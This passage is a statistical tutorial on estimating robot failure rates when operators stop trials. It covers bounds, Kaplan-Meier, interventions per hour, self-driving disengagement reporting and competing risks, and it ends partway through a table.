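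| Assumption about the stopped trials | Range for q | Robot-alone failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 12% to 50% |
| At most half would have failed | 0 to 0.5 | 12% to 31% |
| They were at least as likely to fail as the trials that ran on | 0.194 to 1 | 19.4% to 50% |
| Both of the above | 0.194 to 0.5 | 19.4% to 31% |
| They were exactly as likely to fail as the trials that ran on | 0.194 | 19.4% |

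People who disagree about the operator's judgement can each choose the row that matches their view, but all of them should accept the top row. Manski calls this a "domain of consensus". Lower rows give more useful answers that fewer people will believe, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

Wide bounds can also be enough for a decision. A buyer who won't accept a failure rate above 10% can turn this arm down without knowing q, because even counting every stop as a success gives a rate of 12%. With 100 trials, chance could still explain the difference, since the interval around 12% starts at 7.0%. More trials would help, because with 1,000 in the same proportions the interval would start at 10.1%.

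### When a simple count is good enough

Counting stops as failures is right for measuring how often the arm finishes the job without a stop. It also gives nearly the right robot-alone failure rate if operators stop only trials that are already lost, because q is then close to 1. Otherwise it gives an upper bound on that rate, which suits a buyer who would rather reject a good arm than accept a bad one.

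Counting stops as failures is not necessarily cautious when comparing two groups. Regulators of medical trials recommend a similar rule, counting patients with missing outcomes as not having responded to treatment. *Imputation strategies when a continuous outcome is to be dichotomized* (Floden and Bell, 2019) tested this rule in simulated trials and found that it sometimes exaggerated the difference between two treatments and sometimes understated it. Counting stops as failures could even reverse the ranking of two robots.

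Counting stops as successes gives the correct supervised failure rate, which is 12% in the example. Reporting the result as "88% success" would be inaccurate, though, because the arm delivered only 50 glasses. An accurate description is "12 glasses broken in 100 supervised trials".

Dropping a trial is right when the reason is unrelated to how well the robot would have done. In the chess-playing robot tests in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), evaluators never discard a trial because the robot failed, and they repeat a trial only if the set-up was wrong, such as when a king was on the wrong square. This works if they check the board as carefully after a success as after a failure. If they looked for set-up faults only after failures, they would remove failed trials but keep successful ones with the same faults.

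Sometimes a reason for excluding a trial only seems unrelated to the outcome. *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026), a study of simulated eye surgery, excluded two aborted recordings for having less than 10 seconds of instrument data or an empty file that nobody could verify. It calls this "a criterion independent of task outcome". But a short recording could also mean that something went wrong early, although excluding two trials out of 160 can't change the results much.

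Even a power cut, which has nothing to do with the arm, can be a poor reason to drop a trial if it comes partway through. Suppose the power fails just as the arm finishes carrying the glass along the table edge. The arm has completed two of the three stages, so it could only break the glass in the last one. In the invented data, 6 of the 60 trials that began the last stage failed, or 10%, so the interrupted trial probably had a lower chance of failing than the 19.4% implied by dropping it. Dropping such trials therefore makes the arm look worse than it is.

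## Treating stops as censored trials with the Kaplan-Meier estimate

If a power cut interrupts the arm after it has carried the glass along the table edge, excluding the trial discards the data from two finished stages. The Kaplan-Meier estimate keeps this data by counting a stopped trial as at risk of failure until it stopped, then removing it without recording a failure or a success.

Kaplan and Meier described the method in 1958, in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, for medical follow-up and for life tests of parts such as vacuum tubes. They called the event of interest a death, and anything that prevented the tester from observing it a loss. In the glass trials, a broken glass is a death and a stop is a loss.

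One of Kaplan and Meier's examples shows how badly dropping censored items can distort a survival estimate. A tester puts 100 items on test at the start of 1955 and another 1,000 a year later, and stops at the end of 1956. 15 items from the first batch have lasted two years, and 250 from the second are still working after one. Dropping those 250 leaves 15 two-year survivors among 850 items, or 1.8%, which Kaplan and Meier call absurd, since the first batch alone gives 15%. Their method uses both batches for the first year, which 280 of 1,100 items survived, and only the first batch for the second year, which 15 of the remaining 30 survived. Multiplying the two shares gives a two-year survival estimate of 12.7%.

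### Multiplying the stages

The calculation for the 100 invented trials has three steps instead of two. For each stage, the analyst divides the number of trials that got through without a breakage by the number at risk, then multiplies the results together.

| Stage | At risk | Broken glasses | Share that got through | Product so far | Estimated share failed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pick up | 100 | 2 | 98/100 = 0.98 | 0.98 | 2.0% |
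| 2. Carry | 80 | 4 | 76/80 = 0.95 | 0.931 | 6.9% |
| 3. Set down | 60 | 6 | 54/60 = 0.90 | 0.838 | 16.2% |

The estimated robot-alone failure rate is therefore 16.2%. The general formula is:

Ŝ(t) = ∏ (1 − dⱼ/rⱼ), multiplied over all failure times tⱼ up to t

Ŝ(t) is the estimated share of trials that would run past time t without failing if nobody stopped them. At each failure time, dⱼ is the number of failures and rⱼ is the number of trials at risk just before that time.

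Survival curves are usually plotted against time, but the table uses stages. The estimate depends only on the order of the failures and stops, so using seconds would give the same answer if each stage took the same time in every trial. If some trials are slower, stages are probably the better choice, because at 11 seconds one arm may be holding a glass over the table edge while another is still reaching for its glass.

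The encyclopedia entry *Kaplan–Meier Estimator* describes an equivalent calculation, which it credits to Efron, that makes it easier to see what happens to the stopped trials. Every trial starts with a weight of 1. When the operator stops a trial, the trials still running share its weight equally:

- After pick-up, 80 trials share the weight of the 18 stopped ones, so each now counts as 1.225 trials. The 4 glasses broken during carrying count as 4.9.
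- After carrying, 60 trials share the weight of the 16 stopped ones, so each counts as about 1.55. The 6 glasses broken during setting down count as 9.3.

Adding the 2 glasses broken during pick-up gives 16.2 failures per 100 trials, as before. More than half of that comes from the six glasses broken in the last stage, because the 60 trials that reached that stage also represent 34 that didn't.

### Allowing for chance

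The usual standard error for the estimate comes from Greenwood's formula:

SE = Ŝ(t) × √( Σ dⱼ / [rⱼ(rⱼ − dⱼ)] )

For the glass trials, the standard error is 0.838 × √(2/(100 × 98) + 4/(80 × 76) + 6/(60 × 54)) = 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the estimated failure probability gives a 95% interval of about 7.7% to 24.8%. The last stage contributes about two thirds of the sum under the square root, so extra trials would narrow the interval most if they reached that stage.

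A symmetric interval fits badly when the rate is close to zero. The encyclopedia entry recommends one that works better in small samples, with limits found by raising Ŝ to the power exp(±1.96 × SE/(Ŝ ln Ŝ)). For the glass trials, the resulting interval for the failure rate runs from 9.5% to 27.0%.

Both intervals allow only for chance, not for any difference between the stopped trials and the rest.

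### When failures and stops fall in the same interval

Placing each stage's stops after its failures follows Kaplan and Meier's convention for ties, which treats a death recorded at age t as happening slightly before t and a loss recorded at t as happening slightly after. They pictured a tester who inspects a group of items, counts the dead ones and then removes some of the survivors, so the deaths do come first.

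In robot trials, stops and failures can come in any order within a stage, although the operator can't stop a trial that has already failed. Kaplan and Meier suggest assuming that half of such losses came before the deaths and half after. The operator's 18 stops during pick-up would then leave 91 trials at risk instead of 100, and the final estimate would be 17.2%. Assuming that every stop came before the failures would give 18.3%.

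A difference of two percentage points is small compared with the width of the intervals, and logging exact times avoids most of the problem. But the order of stops and failures matters more when stages are long and stops are common. If a single stage covered the whole trial, placing all the stops after the failures would give 12%, the same as counting them as successes, and placing them all before the failures would give 19.4%, the same as dropping them.

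### What the estimate assumes about the operator

The estimate is right only if, at each moment, the trials that the operator stopped were as likely to fail later as the trials that continued. Statisticians call this condition independent censoring. *Treatment Effect Estimation in Causal Survival Analysis* (2025) similarly requires the cases censored at a given time to be representative of all cases still at risk then. Overgaard and Hansen (2019), in *On the assumption of independent right censoring*, sort eight versions of the condition into a weaker and a stronger group. The weaker versions are enough for the estimate to approach the right answer as trials accumulate, while the stronger ones require the stopped trials to be representative.

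Under the stronger version, it is possible to work out how many of the 38 stopped trials would have failed:

| Stopped at the end of | Stops | Chance of failing in the remaining stages | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 18 | 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5% | 2.6 |
| Carry | 16 | 10% | 1.6 |
| Set down | 4 | 0%, since no stage remains | 0 |
| All stages | 38 | | 4.2 |

Together with the 12 broken glasses, these 4.2 failures make up the 16.2%. The share of stopped trials that would have failed, q, is 4.2/38, or 11%. This is even lower than the 19.4% implied by dropping the stopped trials, because a stopped trial has already survived part of the task. Kaplan-Meier therefore makes an assumption more favorable to the robot than dropping the stops does, even though it may seem more careful.

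If q is 11%, about 34 of the 38 stops were unnecessary. During carrying, the operator stopped 16 trials as too dangerous to continue, but only 10% of them would have ended with a broken glass, the same rate as among the 60 that the operator let run. It is hard to believe that a trained operator who can see the glass heading for the edge would do no better than choosing trials at random.

If half of the stopped trials would have failed, the true failure rate is 31%, outside both intervals above. The estimate can also be too high. An operator who dislikes fast movements might stop trials that were going better than average. If none of the 38 stopped trials would have failed, the true rate is 12%.

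Kaplan and Meier warned that the assumption "deserves careful scrutiny". According to *Effect of Right Censoring Bias on Survival Analysis* (Barrajón and Barrajón, 2020), no statistical test can prove the assumption or rule it out, so scrutinizing it requires knowing why the operator pressed the button.

Barrajón and Barrajón simulated groups of 1,000 patients with complete records and then hid some of the endings in different ways. When they gave each patient a random cut-off time, or ended the whole study on one date, the survival curves matched the complete records. But the curves overestimated survival when they selected patients at random and cut each record short by a random amount. The more patients they selected, the larger the error.

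The selection was random, but each record's cut-off depended on when that patient's event was due. For example, a patient due to die in the tenth month might drop out of the data in the eighth. Timely stops follow the same pattern, since the operator presses the button because a failure seems seconds away.

Barrajón and Barrajón also built indices to warn of this bias. One compares how late the events and the censored cases occur. It did no better than guessing in simulations with a wide range of event times and with patients who never had the event. Most robot trials resemble those patients, because a trial that reaches the tray never fails. A second index did much better, but they set its threshold using simulated patients, so it may not work for robots.

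### Stops that can reasonably be censored

The assumption is reasonable for stops that are unrelated to how the trial is going, such as power cuts, fire alarms and shifts that end at a fixed time. Kaplan and Meier's 250 surviving items are an example, since the testing simply ended.

A stop can also depend on factors the analysis accounts for. *OSCAR* (2026) uses the Kaplan-Meier estimate for a mobile robot that finds its path blocked and must decide how long to wait. The event is the obstacle moving away, and a wait is right-censored if the robot takes another route first. *OSCAR* fits a separate curve for each class of obstacle. If the robot decides when to leave using only the obstacle's class and the time waited so far, censoring causes no bias, because each curve compares obstacles of one class after equal waits. If the robot also gave up sooner on obstacles that looked abandoned, it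 would leave before the longest blockages ended, and the curves would show obstacles clearing too quickly.

Testers don't have to treat every stop in the same way. Suppose that power cuts and shift ends caused 8 of the 18 stops after pick-up, while the other 30 stops in the data set were for safety. The tester could censor the 8 and calculate worst-case bounds for the 30:

- If all 30 safety stops would have failed, the shares getting through the stages are 88/100, 60/80 and 50/60. Their product is 0.55, so the failure rate is 45%.
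- If none of them would have failed, they stay in the at-risk group to the end. The shares are 98/100, 86/90 and 80/86, and the failure rate is 12.9%.

A range of 12.9% to 45% is only a little narrower than the original 12% to 50%, but it requires an assumption about power cuts and shift ends that most people would accept. Using Kaplan-Meier for all 38 stops gives a single number, but requires the same assumption about the operator's judgement.

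Even harmless stops cause trouble if they leave too few trials running. If no trial reaches the last stage, the data contain nothing about it. When the longest observation is censored, Kaplan and Meier say only that later survival lies between zero and the last estimate. The EndoRSI control program that needed an emergency stop in all 16 attempts is an extreme case. If all 16 were censored, the curve would show no failures up to the last stop and then end. The method also needs trials with a clear beginning and end, so a rate per hour is better for a robot that an operator keeps restarting.

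### How PhAIL treats timeouts and safety stops

Arkhangelskiy used the Kaplan-Meier estimate in PhAIL, the bin-to-bin picking benchmark published in May 2026, but with success as the event of interest. The curve shows the share of picks the robot has completed after a given number of seconds. Kaplan and Meier allowed for this by noting that an analyst can redefine which events are deaths and which are losses.

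The benchmark compares four publicly available control models on one Franka arm. Arkhangelskiy trained all four on the same 449 demonstrations, about 13 hours of robot operation. In each test episode, the model has 30 seconds per item, roughly ten times what a person needs by hand, so a typical episode with eight items lasts up to four minutes. A scheduler picks the model at random and the operator doesn't know which one is running, which makes it harder for the operator to favour one. For comparison, a person also steered the same arm by remote control.

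| Controlled by | Episodes | Episodes with a safety stop | Average time per pick, capped at 240 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPI | 165 | 4.2% | 77.7 s |
| GR00T | 165 | 4.2% | 77.2 s |
| ACT | 151 | 2.0% | 100.9 s |
| SmolVLA | 118 | 18.6% | 165.8 s |
| Person, by remote control | 396 | not applicable | 10.5 s |

For each pick, the data contain a time T and a marker E, which is 1 if the pick has a final result and 0 if it is right-censored:

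- A successful pick has E = 1, and T is the time since the previous success or the start of the episode.
- A pick still unfinished when time runs out, or when the operator ends the episode for a reason other than safety, has E = 0. The analyst knows only that success would have taken longer than T.
- A pick that triggers a safety stop has E = 1 and T = ∞. So does an item that leaves the workspace, or one that the robot drops and hasn't collected by the end.

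A pick that never succeeds has an infinite time to success. It stays in the at-risk group for the whole curve, so the curve levels off below 100%. In the averages above, it counts as the full 240 seconds.

Censoring the unfinished picks can make a model look faster than it is. A model that was slow over its first few items has less time left for the next one, so the operator's clock cuts that pick off sooner. Arkhangelskiy found that pick times within an episode are strongly correlated, at 0.66 to 0.71, so the picks cut off early are likely to be slow ones, but the Kaplan-Meier estimate treats them as typical. Arkhangelskiy calculates the uncertainty by resampling whole episodes instead of single picks, which makes the intervals more accurate but doesn't change the estimate.

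### Why censoring a hopeless attempt flatters the robot

Arkhangelskiy could also have censored the picks that triggered safety stops. In an invented example, a model attempts ten picks, and four succeed within 20 seconds. At that point the operator stops two others because the arm is pushing a bin off the table. Of the four still running, three succeed within the next minute and one never does.

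If the two stopped picks have infinite times, the model has succeeded in 7 of 10 picks, or 70%. Censoring them raises the estimated success rate to 85%. After 20 seconds, 60% of the picks are unfinished, and a quarter of those still running never succeed, so the final unfinished share is 0.6 × 0.25 = 15%. Censoring therefore counts the two stopped picks as one and a half successes, even though the arm was pushing a bin off the table in both. If the operator had also stopped the pick that never succeeded, the estimate would have been 100%.

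The real safety stops seem to have been of this hopeless kind. PhAIL's launch announcement says the operator presses the button when, for example, the robot tries to put one bin inside the other or pushes bins off the table. A robot doing either is not about to complete its pick. SmolVLA would probably have gained most from censoring, since it had about 22 episodes with a safety stop, compared with 7 each for OpenPI and GR00T and 3 for ACT. The published rates don't show how much its curve would have risen, because a stop affects one pick and an episode can contain several. But every episode is public, with video and timings, so anyone can repeat the analysis with the stops censored.

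Censoring safety stops would also favour unsafe behaviour over inaction. An arm that does nothing for four minutes stays in the at-risk group throughout and lowers its model's success rate. An arm stopped after five seconds for lunging at the table would leave the group at once and barely lower the rate.

Giving a stopped trial an infinite time counts it as a success when the event is failure, but as a failure when the event is success. In the glass trials, doing this for the 38 stopped trials would give a failure rate of 12% in the first case and 50% in the second.

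Censoring the stops gives different failure rates depending on which event is used. With failure as the event, the rate is 16.2%. PhAIL's approach uses success as the event and would give the 12 broken glasses infinite times. If the 38 stops are censored under this approach, all 50 successes come at the very end, when the at-risk group contains those 50 trials and the 12 broken glasses, which never leave it. The success rate is 50/62, so the failure rate is 19.4%, the same as if the stopped trials had been dropped. This rate is higher because the weight of the stopped trials, in which the glass was still intact, is now spread over all the remaining trials, including those in which it had already broken. PhAIL's unfinished picks share their weight with lost items in the same way, which makes every model look somewhat worse and offsets at least part of the advantage from cutting slow picks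 short.

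## Estimating failures per hour when the robot is restarted after each stop

Many working robots don't run in separate trials. An arm in a packing hall, for example, moves one glass after another until something interrupts it, and then a person clears up and restarts it. The run has no endpoint that counts as a success, so testers measure failures per hour of running instead of the share of trials that fail.

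In the second invented example, a more reliable arm packs glasses into crates. The testers decide in advance to collect 27 hours (1,620 minutes) of autonomous running. They get it in 50 stretches, each lasting from a restart until a glass breaks or someone stops the arm. The end of the test counts as the last stop.

| How the stretch ended | Stretches | Mean length | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
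| Broken glass | 12 | 40 min | 480 min |
| Stop | 38 | 30 min | 1,140 min |
| Either | 50 | 32.4 min | 1,620 min |

### Dividing failures by running time

The simplest model has a constant hazard rate, λ. The arm is then equally likely to break a glass in any minute of running, whether it has just restarted or has been running for an hour. Its chance of running for t minutes without a failure is e^(−λt).

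A stretch that ends in a broken glass after t minutes has probability density λe^(−λt). A stretch that ends in a stop is censored, so it contributes only the probability of lasting t minutes, e^(−λt). Multiplying the terms for all 50 stretches gives the likelihood, which measures how well each value of λ fits the data:

L(λ) = λ¹² × e^(−1620λ)

The likelihood is highest at λ = 12/1,620 per minute, the number of failures divided by the total running time. That is 0.44 failures per hour, or a mean time to failure of 135 minutes. How the running time is divided into stretches doesn't affect the estimate.

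Averaging only the 12 stretches that ended in a broken glass would ignore the 1,140 minutes that the arm ran before stops without breaking anything. Averaging the time between endings of either kind gives 32.4 minutes, but this counts every stop as a failure.

With a constant hazard and a fixed running time, the number of failures follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of seeing 12 or more failures is 2.5% if the expected number is 6.2, and the chance of seeing 12 or fewer is 2.5% if the expected number is 21.0. Dividing 1,620 minutes by these two expected numbers gives an exact 95% interval of about 77 to 261 minutes. If the testers had planned to continue until the twelfth broken glass, the lower limit would be 82 minutes instead.

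The data allow a rough check of the model. If the hazards of failure and of stopping were both constant, stretches ending in failure would be as long on average as stretches ending in a stop. The means are 40 and 30 minutes respectively, but the standard error of the difference is about 11 minutes, so the difference is no evidence against the model. With 12 failures, this check could detect only a large departure from the model.

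The mean of 135 minutes describes the supervised arm without any assumption about the stops. Using it for the unsupervised arm requires assuming independent censoring, as the Kaplan-Meier estimate does, which means that the stops were unrelated to how close the arm was to failing. If three quarters of the stops each prevented an imminent failure, the mean without supervision would be 40 minutes.

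### When nothing has failed yet

Suppose the arm had broken no glasses in the 1,620 minutes. The estimated failure rate would be zero, which is not credible, but the run would still be evidence against high rates. If the true rate is λ failures per minute, the chance of no failures is e^(−1620λ). This chance drops to 5% when λ is 3.0/1,620, or one failure per 540 minutes, which is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. For any run without failures, the limit is one failure per third of the running time.

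The same reasoning requires a very large amount of testing when failures are rare. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) discusses a RAND Corporation calculation for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States have about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its self-driving cars are no worse, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a fatality.

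Zhao and colleagues calculated how much earlier evidence could change that number. If engineers are already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles are enough. If they are only 10% sure, they need 476 million, because the method assumes the least favourable starting belief that fits what the engineers have said. Relying on the shorter test therefore requires good reasons for being 90% sure.

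A robot may also have no recorded failures because an operator stopped it in time. In that case, the limit of one failure per 540 minutes applies only while that operator is present.

### Why "mean time between interventions" includes the operator

Robot developers sometimes report the mean time between interventions, or MTBI. Tommoro Robotics used it in *Habilis-β*, a February 2026 paper on a robot control model. A humanoid robot took objects from two bins and dropped them into boxes moving along a conveyor, and a person reset it whenever it couldn't continue. The definition is:

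MTBI = T/K

T is the length of the run, 3,600 seconds, and K is the number of interventions, with timeouts and operator aborts counted alike.

Habilis-β had an MTBI of 137.4 seconds, or about 26 interventions in an hour, compared with 46.1 seconds, or about 78 interventions, for the publicly available model π0.5. When the developers trained π0.5 on the same kind of data as Habilis-β, its MTBI rose to 94.6 seconds, or about 38 interventions in an hour, which closed about half the gap in MTBI. The remaining difference, between 26 and 38 interventions in one hour each, could easily be due to chance.

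The hazard of an intervention is the hazard of a failure plus the hazard of a stop, and the hazard of a stop depends on the operator as well as the robot. In the invented example, the MTBI is 32.4 minutes, counting both broken glasses and stops because the operator has to restart the arm after either. A more nervous operator might stop the same arm 78 times in the same running time. With 12 broken glasses as before, the MTBI would fall to 18 minutes.

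Timeouts also make the measure depend on the test rules. The simulation had no operator, and its time limits were 15 seconds for two tasks and 30 seconds for a third, so a robot that never finished anything would have an average MTBI of 20 seconds. GR00T N1.5, another public model, completed 1.2 tasks per hour and had an MTBI of 20.4 seconds. Habilis-β completed 572.6 tasks per hour, but its MTBI was only 39.2 seconds.

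A slower version of Habilis-β had an MTBI of 72.4 seconds, even though it completed fewer than half as many tasks as the faster version and had a slightly lower success rate. A fast robot makes more attempts per hour and so has more chances to fail, which is why the developers plot MTBI against tasks per hour instead of ranking robots by MTBI alone. Failures per task would also fairly compare robots that work at different speeds.

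### Which minutes count as running time

The hours in the denominator also need a definition. In *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025), Mattamala, Chebrolu and colleagues sent a four-legged robot on 16 mapping missions in Finland, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. A safety operator walked behind it with a remote control. The researchers counted only the time when the robot was walking autonomously, and they merged commands given within 10 seconds into one intervention, partly because operators reacted differently.

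On one mission, the robot got stuck in a bog and needed a lot of help. Its autonomous stretches lasted a mean of 72 seconds. The mean would have been about 102 seconds if Mattamala and colleagues had included the time under human control. Including that time would make a robot look more reliable when rescues took longer.

For a failure rate, it therefore makes sense to pause the clock while a person is helping. *Practice Is Not Free* does this, and excludes three earlier sessions in which the clock kept running. But a manager planning a shift also needs the total time, because the robot packs nothing while it waits for help.

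Some autonomous time carries little risk of failure. In the same experiments, the robot spent about a quarter of its time returning to its starting pose and waiting for a camera system to check the result. If it can't drop anything while waiting, a slower camera system would lower the failures per hour without making the robot better at the task.

Testers also have to decide how to count the last stretch, which ends because the mission is over. Mattamala and colleagues averaged it in with the others, as if the end of the mission were an intervention. Three missions in Switzerland on plots of the same size had 0, 0 and 1 interventions, and their published MTBIs were 458, 462 and 215 seconds, which average 378 seconds. Treating the mission ends as censored gives an estimate of 1,350 seconds, the total autonomous walking time divided by the one intervention. One intervention is far too few for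 a precise estimate, but when mission ends are averaged in, the result can't exceed the length of the longest mission, however well the robot does.

### Is the robot as good as new after a restart?

If the hazard is constant, restarting the arm doesn't change its chance of failing in the next minute. In practice, the hazard may rise the longer the arm runs, as objects drift out of place and small errors build up. If each restart corrects these problems and leaves the arm "as good as new", frequent stops would keep the failure rate lower than it would be if nobody stopped the arm.

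Early experiments during Habilis-β's development showed signs of this, as models with high success rates in single trials got worse quickly when they had to repeat the task. In the hour-long tests, people also shuffled the objects in the bins after five interventions in a row, which may have given the robot an easier scene than the one it had got stuck in.

A restart can also leave the robot in a worse starting position. In *Practice Is Not Free*, a program for placing a cube worked when the arm began from its usual pose, but failed 5 times out of 5 when each attempt began wherever the last one had ended. Returning the arm to its usual pose between attempts solved the problem.

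After that change, the researchers checked whether one failure made another more likely. The arm placed the cube in 8 of the 13 attempts that immediately followed a failure, compared with 28 of 47 attempts overall. These rates are almost the same, but 13 attempts are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

The opposite assumption, which engineers call "as bad as old", is that a restart leaves the hazard where it was just before the interruption. Testers can look for either pattern if they log both the time since the last restart and the time since the session began. If most failures come late in a stretch, a single constant rate will be misleading.

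### Repeated takeovers in self-driving cars

A robot's hazard can also change over months as its developers update it. Recurrent-event models can account for this because they describe events that happen repeatedly to the same machine, at a rate that can vary over time. Self-driving cars are a public example. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) used to require companies to report disengagements, in which a test car left autonomous mode, usually because the driver took over.

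Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data from Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed reports from December 2017 to November 2019. They modelled the disengagement rate of car i on day t as:

λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is the distance the car drove that day, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is the rate per thousand miles, which all of a company's cars share. Including the distance keeps a company from looking worse just because it drove more. The rate depends on the date, so a disengagement doesn't reset it. This is the "as bad as old" assumption.

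Hong and colleagues estimated that Waymo's rate fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 disengagements per thousand miles, and Cruise's from 0.2 to 0.05. Pony AI's fell from 10 to 0.1, but all its events in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little. Zoox's stayed at about 0.6. They concluded that self-driving cars were becoming more reliable overall.

In September 2026, Pan, Hong and Xie reanalysed the same data with a simpler model in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. Hong worked on both papers. They added up each company's disengagements by month and estimated a constant percentage change from one month to the next. The last column shows their estimates and standard errors converted to percentages.

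| Company | Miles driven | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2,710,136 | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% (−5.1% to +1.0%) |
| Cruise | 1,278,661 | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% (−9.1% to −4.7%) |
| Pony AI | 190,871 | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% (−20.4% to −6.2%) |
| Zoox | 97,780 | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% (−3.6% to +5.5%) |

The rates for Cruise and Pony AI clearly fell, but Waymo's may not have changed. The variance of Waymo's monthly counts was about twice what a Poisson model predicts, so Pan and colleagues multiplied its standard error by √2.03, or about 1.4. Without this correction, the decline would have looked borderline significant. They suggest that changes in the fleet or the mix of routes could explain the extra variation. They recommend continuing to monitor Waymo's rate instead of reporting progress.

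### What a falling disengagement rate can show

Cruise's figures show that its disengagements per mile fell over time. Such a trend is useful for planning how many test drivers to employ and how many miles to schedule. In the 2019 paper, Zhao and colleagues used 51 months of Waymo data to forecast disengagements, correcting the forecasts for past errors.

But they say that reading the rate as a measure of safety is wrong and potentially dangerous. A company that wants a lower rate can discourage its drivers from taking over. Drivers may also pay less attention as the software gets better, and so miss moments when they should step in.

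Suppose a fleet gets into 10 dangerous situations per 100,000 miles and its drivers take over in 9 of them. After an update, there are 8 dangerous situations over the same distance, but the drivers have come to trust the cars and take over in 4. Disengagements have fallen by more than half, while the number of dangerous situations with no takeover has risen from 1 to 4. Pan and colleagues similarly call disengagement a "human-gated surrogate" that misses hazardous behaviour when nobody takes over.

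Differences between companies are even harder to interpret. Zoox tested in downtown San Francisco, where a car presumably meets more difficult situations per mile than on a quiet suburban road. Its higher rate could reflect the streets, the instructions given to its drivers or the software.

### What California now asks companies to report

California no longer collects disengagement reports of this kind. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Under the replacement rule, companies report a takeover only if the test driver was responding to a system failure, so precautionary takeovers no longer count. The rule defines a system failure as a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from reliably doing its part of the driving.

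California approved the new rules on 28 April 2026, with some provisions taking effect at once and others later. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking, miles travelled and broader collision reports among the new measures. The law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) adds that a company's duties depend on its permit and on whether the vehicle needs a driver.

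Leaving out precautionary takeovers removes one source of inflated failure counts, but someone still has to decide why each takeover happened. Suppose a car with no faulty parts misjudges a gap in traffic and the driver brakes in time. If the company doesn't class the misjudgement as a malfunction, it won't report the takeover as a failure.

The old rule could also be read in two ways. The California Code of Regulations defined a disengagement as a deactivation after a detected failure, or one in which safety required the driver to take over immediately. The DMV now says the same rule covered any deactivation, including routine ones. Companies that read it differently would have reported different numbers for the same driving. The new definition is narrower than either reading, so a drop in reported takeovers after the change could be due entirely to the new definition.

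## Treating stops and failures as competing risks

In the Kaplan-Meier estimate, a stopped trial drops out of the data. The analyst can instead treat a stop as one of several ways a trial can end. A trial with the glass ends in a breakage, a stop or a delivery, and whichever comes first rules out the others. Statisticians call such endings competing risks. The usual medical example is a cancer patient who dies of heart disease and so can't die of cancer.

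Each kind of ending has its own hazard, called a cause-specific hazard. Sierra, McLean and colleagues (2026), in *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models*, give the formal definition. With T as the time at which the trial ends for any reason, the hazard of failure is:

h_fail(t) = lim Pr(t ≤ T < t + Δt, and the ending is a failure | T ≥ t) / Δt, as Δt shrinks to zero

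The hazard of a stop has the same form, and the hazards of all the endings add up to the overall hazard. In the invented data, 80 trials begin the carrying stage, in which the arm breaks 4 glasses and the operator stops 16 trials. The hazards for that stage are therefore 5% for failure and 20% for a stop.

The cumulative incidence of failure is the probability that a failure has ended the trial by a given time, with all other endings still possible. A trial can only fail at a given moment if it is still running, so each moment's failure hazard counts in proportion to S(u), the chance that neither a failure nor a stop has happened before time u:

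F_fail(t) = ∫₀ᵗ S(u) h_fail(u) du

### Adding up the endings

The 1978 Aalen-Johansen estimate applies this formula to data. For each stage of the glass trials, the analyst multiplies the share of trials still running by the hazards for that stage, then adds up the results.

| Stage | Share still running at the start | Failure hazard | Stop hazard | Failures added | Stops added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
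| 1. Pick up | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 2. Carry | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 3. Set down | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.067 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| All stages | | | | 0.12 | 0.38 |

The cumulative incidence is 12% for failures and 38% for stops, and the other 50% of trials end in a delivery. Simple counting gives the same numbers, but the method is more useful when some trials have no ending of any kind. Suppose again that power cuts and shift ends caused 8 of the 18 stops after pick-up. If the analyst censors those 8 and treats the 30 safety stops as a competing risk, the failure rate is 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.05 + 0.66 × 0.10 = 13.0%, with 32% stops and 55% deliveries. These figures estimate what the arm and its operator would have done together in an uninterrupted shift, and they assume independent censoring only for the 8 interrupted trials.

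### Why 12% and 16.2% can both be right

The Kaplan-Meier estimate for the same 100 trials was 16.2%, compared with 12% from the competing-risks calculation. Both use failure hazards of 2%, 5% and 10%, but Kaplan-Meier also adds the 4.2 failures expected if the stopped trials had continued. It therefore estimates how often the robot would fail on its own, assuming independent censoring. The 12% is the failure rate under supervision and doesn't depend on that assumption.

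Medical statisticians often warn against the Kaplan-Meier figure. *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data* (2016) recommends cumulative incidence for estimating how often an outcome occurs, because one minus the Kaplan-Meier estimate is biased upward. Cumulative incidence works well for predicting how many glasses a supervised arm will break. But if the arm will run without an operator, even the Kaplan-Meier figure of 16.2% may be far too low, and the cumulative incidence of 12% would be further off.

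Treating the gap between the two figures as a measure of uncertainty would also be a mistake. Wang and Du (2026), in *Competing Risk Analysis in Cardiovascular Outcome Trials*, criticise heart-disease researchers for a similar habit of using a second model to check the first even though the two estimate different quantities. If half of the stopped glass trials would have failed, the robot-alone rate is 31%, well outside the range of 12% to 16.2%.

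### How the operator changes the cumulative incidence

Suppose a different operator stops 50 trials after pick-up and none later, and the failure hazards stay the same. Two glasses break during pick-up, so 48 trials continue after the stops. In those, 2.4 glasses break during carrying and 4.6 during setting down, so the cumulative incidence of failure is 9.0%.

| Operator's behaviour | Cumulative incidence of failure |
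|---|---|
| Never stops the arm | 16.2% |
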